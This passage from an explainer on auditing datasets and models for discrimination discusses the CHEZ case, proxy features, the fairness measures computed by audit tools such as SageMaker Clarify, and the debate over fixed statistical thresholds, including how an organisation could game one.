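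Proving direct discrimination usually requires evidence of the reason for the treatment. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company placed meters more than six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, while customers elsewhere had meters they could easily read. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. It told the Bulgarian court to look at evidence of those reasons, such as the company's statements about who tampered with meters. Such evidence isn't needed when a proxy can't be separated from the protected attribute, as Weerts and colleagues argue is the case for "wife" and sex.

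A proxy score alone supports neither kind of claim. It becomes useful once there is evidence that an organisation relied on the feature, as DUO did in the risk profile that a Dutch court found discriminatory.

### What audit software calculates

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking data and models, offers a set of measures for use before training. The user chooses the protected attribute, the label and the favourable outcome. Four of the measures give these results for the loan file:

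| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | The number of people in each group | 0.20 |
| Difference in proportions of labels | The groups' approval rates | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The distribution of decisions in each group | 0.012 |
| Conditional demographic disparity | Group A's share of refusals and of approvals, within each product | 0 |

The first result shows only that group B is larger, not how the lender treated anyone. The third is the information gain, in nats, that the file would have if the two groups were the same size. The last measure would be 0.146 without the split by product. It averages positive and negative gaps, so it would also be zero for the two bank branches that favoured opposite groups.

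None of these measures comes with a p-value, and a file of 100 applicants with the same proportions would produce the same four results. Amazon's documentation cautions that fairness depends on the application and that choosing a measure involves social and legal considerations. AI Fairness 360, the toolkit mentioned earlier for its method of repairing data, also calculates the gap and the impact ratio for a dataset, here −0.15 and 0.70, without testing either for significance.

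DataEval's parity check, by contrast, uses a chi-squared test for significance and warns the user about small counts. DataEval's Balance function calculates mutual information between factors, and between factors and the label. An auditor could use it to screen for proxies, whereas Clarify's measures compare only the protected attribute with the label.

### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that they make audits comparable and let companies know in advance what they have to meet. Without a threshold, a company can choose the measure that makes it look best, or describe any gap as acceptable. Swisher proposes a threshold based on information gain. The law would presume that a model discriminates by proxy if its output shared more than, for example, 0.1 bits of information with a protected attribute. In Swisher's illustration, a hiring model recommends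 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits.

One advantage is that claimants would not need to identify which of a model's many features caused the gap. Swisher concedes that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but says the four-fifths rule is too, and suggests that agencies could adjust the figure with experience.

Using information gain is a bigger problem than the choice of limit. If a model recommended 65% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size, the impact ratio would be 0.54, but the information gain would be only 0.066 bits, so the model would pass the 0.1-bit limit. A model that recommended 1% of all applicants, all from one group, would also pass, with an information gain of 0.010 bits and an impact ratio of zero. Swisher also suggests a limit of 10% of the protected attribute's entropy, which is the same 0.1 bits when there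 are two equal groups.

Raghavan and Kim object more generally to using such thresholds as a target while building a model. A court judges past decisions, whereas a developer can adjust a model, or the data used to test it, until it passes. In the loan file, for example, if the lender encouraged 200 more people from group B to apply and refused them all, group B's approval rate would fall from 50% to 37.5%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.93 and chi-squared would fall from 21.9 to 0.7, even though group A's applicants would be no better off.

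Raghavan and Kim recommend combining comparisons of selection rates with other tests that developers can run during development, while they still have access to the data and the model. A fixed threshold can still help decide which files need a closer look, especially if it is based on both the size of the gap and its statistical significance, as in Colorado's draft. Requiring organisations to publish the counts as well would let other people apply a different threshold and notice sudden changes in who applied.
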